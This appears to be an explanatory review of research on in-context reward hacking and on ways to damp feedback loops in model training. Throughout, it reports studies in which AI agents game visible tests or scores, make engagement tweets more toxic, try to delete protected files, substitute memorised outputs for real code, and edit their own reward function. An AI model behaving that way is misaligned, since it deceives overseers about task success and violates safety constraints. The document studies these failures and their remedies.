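Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, define in-context reward hacking as optimising an objective during use in a way that creates harmful side effects. The objective may be only implicit in the user's request. Wan and colleagues give a formal version. If $\tau_t$ is everything the agent has done and seen up to step $t$, and people rate it for helpfulness ($R_h$) and safety ($R_s$), then in-context reward hacking means

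$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1).$$

An agent that becomes less safe without getting better at its task doesn't meet this definition.

Pan, Jones and colleagues identify two ways it can happen. In output refinement, the agent improves its own earlier output. In policy refinement, it changes its approach to the task after seeing what happened. ("Policy" here means the agent's strategy, since the weights stay the same.)

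They tested both by placing models in simulated, text-based environments. In the first experiment, a GPT-4 agent had to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieved its previous tweets and rewrote them in context. Simulated people judged the results. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic.

In the second, an AI assistant carried out users' tasks with software tools that sometimes returned errors. The assistant found workarounds and completed more tasks, but some of the workarounds violated safety constraints. Wan and colleagues report that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files. According to the conference slides for the 2024 paper, both kinds of refinement increased with more rounds of feedback.

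Better instructions and larger models did not remove the problem. On their conference poster, Pan, Jones and colleagues point out that people may forget to state a safety constraint, and that models don't always follow the constraints they are given. They also argue that tests on fixed datasets miss the most harmful behaviour because no feedback occurs in them. They recommend testing with more rounds of feedback, simulating more kinds of loop and including unusual events.

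### Repeating the experiments

Those results are from 2024. Wan and colleagues ran similar experiments on four models, using the same set of tweet topics. They also tried a prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of the task. The table shows how often toxicity tended to rise over a run, and how often an agent with simulated tools behaved unsafely.

| Model | Toxicity rose | With safety prompt | Unsafe behaviour | With safety prompt |
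|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 22.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 33.1% | 14.6% |

GPT-3.5's toxicity rose in 54.5% of runs, only slightly more than the half or so expected if it went up and down at random. The other three models show a clearer trend. The safety prompt helped in every case but left a good deal of unsafe behaviour, which broadly supports the 2024 finding. The larger model was not safer in the comparison between Llama and Qwen, as the 405-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen on both measures.

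Tool errors had a less consistent effect. With GPT-3.5, allowing up to two errors per run instead of none increased unsafe behaviour from 10% to 32%, but with up to three it was 8%. Wan and colleagues suspect that the agent gave up when errors were too frequent. GPT-4's rate never rose above the 10% it had without errors. Judging by the percentages, each setting had only about 50 runs, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

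All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Better evidence on newer models comes from programming, where hidden tests can show whether a revision helped. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 184 programming problems and let them revise their programs over several turns. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. The researchers had swapped the expected outputs of two of the visible tests, so a correct program would fail only those two and always get misleading feedback.

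All six models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished with fewer correct programs than they started with. GPT-5's results went up and down because it often followed a wrong test in one turn and undid the change after seeing a correct one. Claude's results kept getting worse, although they had kept improving on problems with undamaged tests. For most models, the most common failure was reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong tests seemed to make sense. Crude cheating, such as hard-coding the expected answer, was relatively rare.

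Training affected how readily a model followed such feedback. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to revise programs, the number of hacking errors they identified rose from 229 to 855. When the training included examples with wrong feedback, the number fell to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems.

A feedback loop isn't always necessary, however. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models, without any training on the tasks, scored well on the reward they could see but poorly on hidden safety objectives.

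### Essays that improve only for their judge

In the tweet experiments, the harm was a side effect, but a loop can also make the judge's score a poor measure of what it is supposed to measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024; a different Pan) demonstrated this with 23 college application essays written by people.

The same model acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge graded an essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested improvements, then the author revised it. Each essay went through five rounds of this with GPT-3.5 in both roles, and five with GPT-4. The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities degrees or jobs teaching humanities to grade the essays by the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions from the same series of revisions.

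With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the people's scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both, but the people saw no lasting improvement in depth, detail or style.

The researchers also gave each essay to an "offline" judge, the same model without the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, so GPT-3.5 could grade these essays reasonably well. The inflation came from grading them as part of the conversation.

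In a published sample run, the scores followed the writing only loosely. Over two edits that mostly replaced words with synonyms and added a closing reflection, the judge raised the style score from 5 to 8. The next edit left the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7.

With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still generous, but the scores people gave also rose in the later rounds. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

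Pan, He and colleagues then varied whether the author and the judge each saw only the last round of the conversation or the last three. When both saw the same amount, the judge's scores were clearly higher than people's, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant.

Giving only one of the two roles more context helped, which is a little surprising. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. The instructions that distinguish the roles also make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation gets longer. But each combination had only 23 essays, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected. The researchers also did not test different models as author and judge, which would be an obvious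 way to reduce shared mistakes.

### Code optimised against a cheap measure

An agent that optimises code can spend hours editing it, testing it and keeping the best version without anyone checking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement, 2026) measured how often the resulting gains were real.

They used 43 tasks on speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that run basic operations on a graphics chip, and ten algorithm problems. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked for 100 steps per task. The researchers ran everything three times in each of five configurations, four of which had the agent review its own work for cheating.

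The agent saw only a public score that took little compute to measure. For kernels, the public score was the kernel's speed by itself, while the hidden test measured the speed of training a whole model that used it. For the algorithm problems, the public score used a limited set of test cases and the hidden score used the full set. The study counted it as reward hacking when the public score improved but the hidden one did not.

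This happened in 73.8% of kernel optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the public and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Possible shortcuts include switching off the gradient calculations that training needs and making a kernel work for only a few input shapes. Once an agent finds such a shortcut, its later edits tend to build on it.

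The 73.8% probably overstates how often agents cheated. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and the agent doubles its speed, training gets only about 1% faster, which measurement noise could easily hide. The study would then count a real but minor speedup as reward hacking. The figure is better evidence of how often the proxy score was misleading than of how often agents cheated.

Asking the agent to review its own work had mixed results. On kernels, a review after a random 15% of steps reduced the rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help. Reviewing after every significant public gain reduced the rate to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm problems.

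The same team's *SpecBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 larger projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked features individually, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but longer searches didn't reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden results, and sometimes widened it. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

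In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then replaced it with a 2,900-line table of memorised outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. As with best-of-$N$ sampling, the selection rule alone was enough to favour the worse answer. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together, which may be incompetence as much as reward hacking.

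### When the audience or the judge changes

Most of these cases optimise a fixed outside measure in small steps. The code tests are the same at step 100 as at step 1, and a simulated reader that doesn't remember earlier tweets should judge the same tweet the same way each time. But the agent starts each round from its latest output, so small changes can add up, as with re-anchoring, even if nothing in the loop amplifies them.

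An agent that uses tools changes its surroundings, so it is in a closed loop, like a thermostat. The loop is self-reinforcing only if one unsafe action makes the next more likely or more serious, and none of these experiments measured whether this happens.

The essay experiment comes closer, because the judge's scoring changed. The judge in the conversation scored the essays higher than the offline judge did, so earlier rounds affected the score a given essay received. That makes it a closed feedback loop under the test used for training. It isn't clear that the gain was above 1, since the scores levelled off within five rounds. Researchers could test this by inserting an inflated grade into the conversation and checking whether the excess grows or fades in later rounds.

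On a real social network, the audience can change too. If angry tweets attract followers who like anger and drive others away, the next angry tweet will get more engagement than the last. Wan and colleagues made their simulation slightly more realistic by having several agents compete. After each round, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging tweet, and every agent used it as a starting point. Wan and colleagues say this reinforced the harmful side effects, but toxicity rose in 68.9% of GPT-4's runs, compared with 76.0% when GPT-4 worked alone. The same model also judged every round, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when readers' tastes change.

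*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are language models. Because the models read one another's posts, each model's audience can change in response to what it reads. Over time, a detector could more easily identify the posts as machine-written, which the paper takes as a sign that the models were reinforcing one another's style. The trend is suggestive, but an update to the underlying models could also have caused it.

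In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose 99 changes to another agent's code over eight days. They accepted only versions that improved on hidden scores, seven in all, and each accepted version became the starting point for the next. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the selection never targeted it directly. This is good evidence that repeated optimisation doesn't have to make reward hacking worse, provided that the agent can't see the score used to select versions.

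The agent proposing the changes stayed the same throughout the main run, so better versions didn't make later improvements easier to find. The seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. When the researchers let an improved agent propose the changes instead, it also found improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it was better at this than the original.

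A habit that starts in the context can also become permanent. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game a task by reflecting on their earlier attempts, without any training on such tasks. Adding this reflection to a training method made GPT-4o-mini more likely to learn gaming strategies, and in the most extreme cases the model edited its own reward function. A developer who trains on an agent's highest-scoring attempts could therefore preserve a trick that would otherwise disappear when the conversation ended.

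## Ways to damp a self-reinforcing loop

A habit has to pass through several links to grow from one round of training to the next. The system shows people its output, and the developer turns their reactions into rewards or examples, starts training again from an earlier model, and releases the result. Weakening any of these links lowers the loop gain.

### Exposure: correcting for what the system chose to show

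Over 1,000 visits, a site shows one ad 90% of the time and gets 90 clicks. It shows another ad 10% of the time and gets 12 clicks. A system that counts clicks will strongly favour the first ad. Dividing each ad's clicks by its share of displays estimates how many clicks it would have received if shown on all 1,000 visits. The estimate is 90 / 0.9 = 100 for the first ad and 12 / 0.1 = 120 for the second, so the second seems better.

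This method is inverse-probability weighting. To estimate how many clicks per visit a different display rule would earn, a developer can use the formula in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025):

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i)}{b(a_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the ad that appeared on visit $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the visitor clicked, $b$ is the probability with which the site showed that ad, and $\pi$ is the probability under the new rule. Developers can use the same idea in training. *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (2015) describes the common practice of giving each example collected through exploration a weight of one over its probability of display.

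If luck raised the first ad's share of displays from 90% to 95%, it would get about 95 clicks, but its corrected count would still be 100. On average, an accidental lead in displays no longer raises the corrected count, so the gain through this link is zero. This works only if the site chooses ads at random with known probabilities and gives every ad some chance of appearing, because weighting cannot correct the record of an ad that never appeared.

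The estimate is noisy when an ad is rarely shown, because each click counts for a lot. With 10 clicks instead of 12, the second ad's corrected count would have equaled the first's. Chance can easily change a count of 12 by three or so, which changes the corrected count by about 30. The site would need roughly 12,000 visits before a difference of this size reached two standard errors. If it showed the second ad on only 1% of visits, each click would count as 100, and the estimate would usually be 0, 100 or 200.

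Bottou and colleagues dealt with this on Bing by discarding observations with very large weights. They got consistent results with a limit equal to the fifth-largest weight in the data. Discarding observations biases the estimate, but they could calculate the largest error this might cause. If that error is large, the site needs to explore more widely. If the remaining uncertainty comes from a small sample, more of the same data is enough. However, the discarded observations are often the ones about options the site rarely showed. In an estimate of what would happen if the site always showed the second ad, every click on that ad has a weight of 10, so a limit of 5 would remove them all.

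The problem gets much worse with many options. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a system that spreads 10,000 exploratory displays over a million items, each with a 1% click rate. About 100 displays lead to a click, usually on an item shown only once. One click from one display looks much better than any established item's record. The paper argues that this is why such weighting has had little impact on production systems. The weighting probably worked on Bing because Bottou and colleagues randomised a single number, the reserve, which affected all the ads.

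Exploration also means showing people things they may not want, though this did little harm on Bing. The randomised pages had slightly more ads in the main column than pages in ordinary traffic, but clicks and revenue per page did not differ significantly.

The benefits of exploration are harder to measure. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often have neutral or negative results. Both groups of users share one collection of videos, so if exploration helps a new video find its audience, both groups benefit. On a short-video platform with billions of users, the researchers therefore gave each group its own collection of videos. One group's recommender reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, and each video competed normally once it had received a set number of positive reactions.

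Over three months, about 50% more videos became popular in the exploring group, whether popular meant 10,000 positive reactions or 10 million. The gap grew over time, partly because creators in that group made more videos that found an audience. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid random parts of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over the test. They conclude that exploration improves the long-term experience by enlarging the collection, but this conclusion combines two experiments, and satisfaction was measured by predicted survey answers.

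*PIE* (2023) reports weaker results at another company, where exploration created more strong connections between users and creators but had no significant effect on how much video people watched or how often they returned.

Exploration leaves the taste loop in place, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, and it is difficult to apply to chat assistants. The probability that a model writes any particular long answer is tiny, so weights based on it would be useless. A developer could instead weight kinds of answer. If an assistant corrects users' mistakes only 5% of the time, each rating of a correction would get a weight of 20. This requires sorting the answers reliably, and if the assistant almost never corrects anyone, there will be too few ratings to use.

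### The reward: fixing it, capping it or subtracting from it

Amodei and colleagues propose training the reward function in advance, separately from the system that will optimise it. The system's outputs then can't affect how the developer scores them, which breaks the loop at this point. This is why the frozen judge in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did much less damage than the changing one.

The drawback is that the reward can't learn anything new, which Amodei and colleagues warn may create other vulnerabilities. This method also loses the correction that Wolf and colleagues got from training a new reward model each round, and it doesn't stop re-anchoring from raising agreement, as in the five-round example.

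Their second proposal is to cap the reward, which limits strategies that rarely succeed but get a very large reward when they do. In the earlier example with a rare, charming answer that scores 5, a cap of 1 would reduce agreement after training at a pressure of 1 from 59% to about 10%.

A cap also removes the incentive to do better than the cap, so an excellent correction would earn no more than an adequate one. It doesn't prevent cheating that earns an ordinary reward, as when a cleaning robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. If agreeing answers score only slightly higher than corrections, as in the five-round example, a cap above both scores has no effect. Amodei and colleagues add that a developer may have to cap the total reward instead of the reward for each step.

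They also suggest designing agents that optimise some things while remaining indifferent to others, such as people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues applied a version of this to a simulated recommender, which they penalised for shifting users' preferences. The penalty addresses the taste loop directly, but it requires estimating how people's preferences would have developed without the recommender.

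### The smallest penalty that stops agreement rising

Shapira and colleagues derive a more targeted correction. It selects the policy closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce, among policies that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the reference model does.

As before, $p$ is the reference model's share of agreeing answers, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average weights of agreeing and corrective answers. If this ratio is 1 or less, agreement doesn't rise and no correction is necessary. Otherwise, the closest policy follows in three steps:

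1. The constraint concerns only the total share of agreeing answers. Changing the proportions within the agreeing group, or within the corrective group, would add distance without helping to meet it. The closest policy therefore keeps those proportions and only moves probability from one group to the other.
2. The further the total share moves from the one that ordinary training would produce, the greater the distance. The closest permitted share is therefore exactly $p$.
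3. To get back to $p$, the odds of agreement must shrink by a factor of $m_0/m_1$. Subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies those odds by $e^{-\kappa\lambda}$.

Setting $e^{-\kappa\lambda}$ equal to $m_0/m_1$ gives

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the five-round example, the penalty equals the reward gap, so agreement stays at 20%. In the example with charming answers, the right penalty is zero at a pressure of 0.2 but about 1.76 at a pressure of 1.

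A developer who re-anchors would have to remeasure the penalty each round. After one round with the penalty of 1.76, 20% of answers still agree, but nearly all of those are now the charming kind. Keeping the same penalty for a second round would raise agreement to about 69%. Preventing that increase would take a penalty of about 3.9.

To apply the correction, a developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief, whether each answer agrees with it, and the average weights of the two kinds of answer. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It keeps average agreement across those prompts steady, but agreement can still rise on some if it falls on others.

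Detecting agreement is the hardest part. The detector could be a language model judge, a small classifier or a probe that reads the assistant's internal activity. But people often imply their views, and an answer can endorse a view by what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector teaches the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the developer wrongly marks true beliefs as false, the penalty also discourages the model from agreeing when the user is right.

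Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling. They say it is unclear whether their smaller penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder ones do. Their penalty only stops agreement from rising, so a model that was already sycophantic remains so.

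### The starting point: where to restart and what to stay close to

A developer who trains in rounds chooses separately which model's weights to start from and which reference model the KL penalty measures distance from.

Wolf and colleagues compared starting points for each of four training rounds. They got the best results by restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model and training the reward model on preference data from all rounds so far. When models continued from the previous round, their answers became less varied, and their average true score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of models was a reasonable compromise, especially with a larger reward model.

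Restarting therefore discards the old policy's unwanted behaviours while keeping the information in its data, but the training has to be repeated each time. Restarting also mostly worked better in Roe and colleagues' experiments with implanted traits, although Guo and colleagues' models drifted towards regular grammar even when restarted.

Choosing a reference involves a similar trade-off. A fixed reference limits the cumulative drift that *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* describes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, a drifting run looks successful because its reward rises steadily, but the model keeps moving further from the original and its score on a separate test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends keeping the original reference, then raising the penalty or stopping earlier.

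A fixed reference can stall long training runs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training on verifiable rewards tends to stop improving after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated penalty for drifting from the reference outweighs the reward. ProRL avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) similarly found that a fixed reference limited drift in image generators, but a large penalty slowed learning and a poor reference could pull the model towards low-quality images.

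The better choice probably depends on the reward. If a program checks each answer, the reward is harder to exploit, and a model that moves far from its starting point may just have learned more. The same distance is more worrying if the reward comes from people's ratings.

KL penalties, which Lambert describes as the most popular safeguard of this kind in 2026, can also fail in the short run. *ARMOR* (2026) tested one on a model that was beginning to overoptimise, using the model's best version so far as the reference. Even with the penalty's weight raised to 0.1, training became unstable after a brief improvement. *ARMOR* notes that the usual penalty discourages answers the reference would rarely give, but doesn't discourage dropping answers the reference would often give. A model can therefore collapse onto one shortcut with little penalty if the reference already used it sometimes.

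A KL penalty can be too weak to stop a model from learning to always agree with users. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing gets half a point more reward than correcting it. A model that always agrees raises its average reward by 0.4. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 1.6, so with a weight of 0.1 the penalty is only 0.16.

### The data: what to filter out and what to keep

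Filtering model-written text from the training data weakens the data loop. In the earlier example, human writing makes up half the data and a habit's gain is 0.5. A filter that removes four-fifths of the model-written text leaves one part model-written text to five parts human writing, which lowers the gain to about 0.17.

Lowering the gain doesn't remove a habit if something else keeps adding to it. Suppose a reward adds one unit of a verbal tic in each generation. The tic would settle at 2 units with a gain of 0.5 and at 1.2 units with a gain of 0.17. Fixing the reward is more effective. In the goblin case, OpenAI lowered the gain and fixed the reward.

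The kinds of errors a filter makes matter as much as its average accuracy. A filter that recognises model-written text by its most obvious habits lets subtler ones through. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, even conversations that passed a filter taught the model to give harmful encouragement. Filters also remove useful data, such as legitimate mentions of frogs, and developers often deliberately include good model-written answers in fine-tuning data.

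Sometimes it is better to stop discarding data. Cursor, for example, began counting Composer's broken tool calls as negative examples. The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier example, where every real attempt at a hard task failed, an equal penalty for real attempts and broken calls would keep broken calls at 10%. They would become rarer only if the penalty for broken calls were larger or some real attempts succeeded.

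A developer who keeps failures in the training data also has to decide whether the model caused them. If a tool is down for an hour and the developer counts every failed call as the model's mistake, the model may learn to avoid the tool, much as Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to steer users away from booking.

### Release: tests, vetoes and comparison groups

A check before release can keep bad behaviour from reaching users and affecting the ratings used in the next round. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases, and to give more weight to the judgement of people who spend time talking to the model.

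Testers' judgement is valuable because it doesn't come from the ratings that trained the model. But their impressions are hard to compare between releases, and if the company lets a tester veto an update, it may withhold one that users want. People who volunteer for early testing may also be more enthusiastic about the product than most, so their approval is weaker evidence than their complaints.

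A sycophancy test should compare each update with an old, fixed model as well as the previous release. If a company blocks an update only if it agrees with false beliefs at least 3 percentage points more often than the last one, ten updates that each add 2 points would all pass, adding 20 points in total. The test also has to cover the users who are most at risk, since standard tests missed the harm in Williams and colleagues' models when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable.

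OpenAI had used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5, so the model's lower sycophancy is better evidence that changing the reward works than that release checks do. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the checks work, because a company may never announce that it blocked an update.

Long-term satisfaction is harder to fake than an immediate thumbs-up, but it takes months to measure. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender that learned to predict a show's long-term value, measured by how much people listened over 60 days, from early signs. In an A/B test, the system recommended shows with little lasting appeal less often than a version that waited for the full results. Most of the reduction was among the least "sticky" half of recent shows.

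This is good evidence that companies can train on slower signals without waiting months for them. The signal itself is flawed, though, because people also return to things that are merely habit-forming. For a chat assistant, such a reward would probably discourage compliments that become tiresome after a week, but it could encourage flattery that makes people more dependent, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the approving chatbot.

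A company could measure the taste loop more directly by keeping a random group of users on an older assistant for several months while the others use the new one. Both groups would then rate the same answers, and the company would train two copies of one model, each on one group's ratings. Suppose the new assistant had agreed with users' mistakes 10 points more often than the old one. If the copy trained on ratings from the new assistant's users then agreed 3 points more often than the other copy, the gain through users' tastes would be about 0.3.

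The group kept on the old model has to be chosen at random. Subscribers who chose to stay with GPT-4o would be a biased sample, because they already liked its manner. Keeping people on an old model also denies them improvements, and the company would have to make exceptions for safety fixes. The groups would still influence each other somewhat, because people on the old model read things that others wrote with the new one.

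### Errors that the reward and the test share

These remedies all depend on a signal that can show when something has gone wrong. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for how often an ad appeared, but the result is still a click count, which may be a poor measure of usefulness. A fixed reference limits how far a model moves towards a bad target but doesn't improve the target. A release test can't detect flattery if it measures the same approval that led the model to flatter in training.

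Using several signals helps only if their errors differ. Amodei and colleagues proposed combining rewards, but acknowledged that some bad behaviour could affect all of them "in a correlated manner". For example, three reward models might each overrate flattering answers by 1 point because they learned from similar raters, and each might also make its own random errors. Averaging them would reduce the random errors but leave the extra point. A fourth reward model, trained on the same kind of ratings and used as the release test, would also overrate flattering answers.

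The agreement penalty can also fail. If the people who label the detector's training data believe that muscle turns into fat, they won't mark an answer that says so as agreement with a false belief. The reward, the penalty and the test would then all treat the mistake as correct, whichever model the developer starts from.

Better checks come from outside the loop. A developer can run hidden tests on code, and an advertiser can count sales. For personal advice, the closest equivalent may be to ask people months later how their decisions turned out. This is slow, and people who followed flattering advice may remember it as better than it was.
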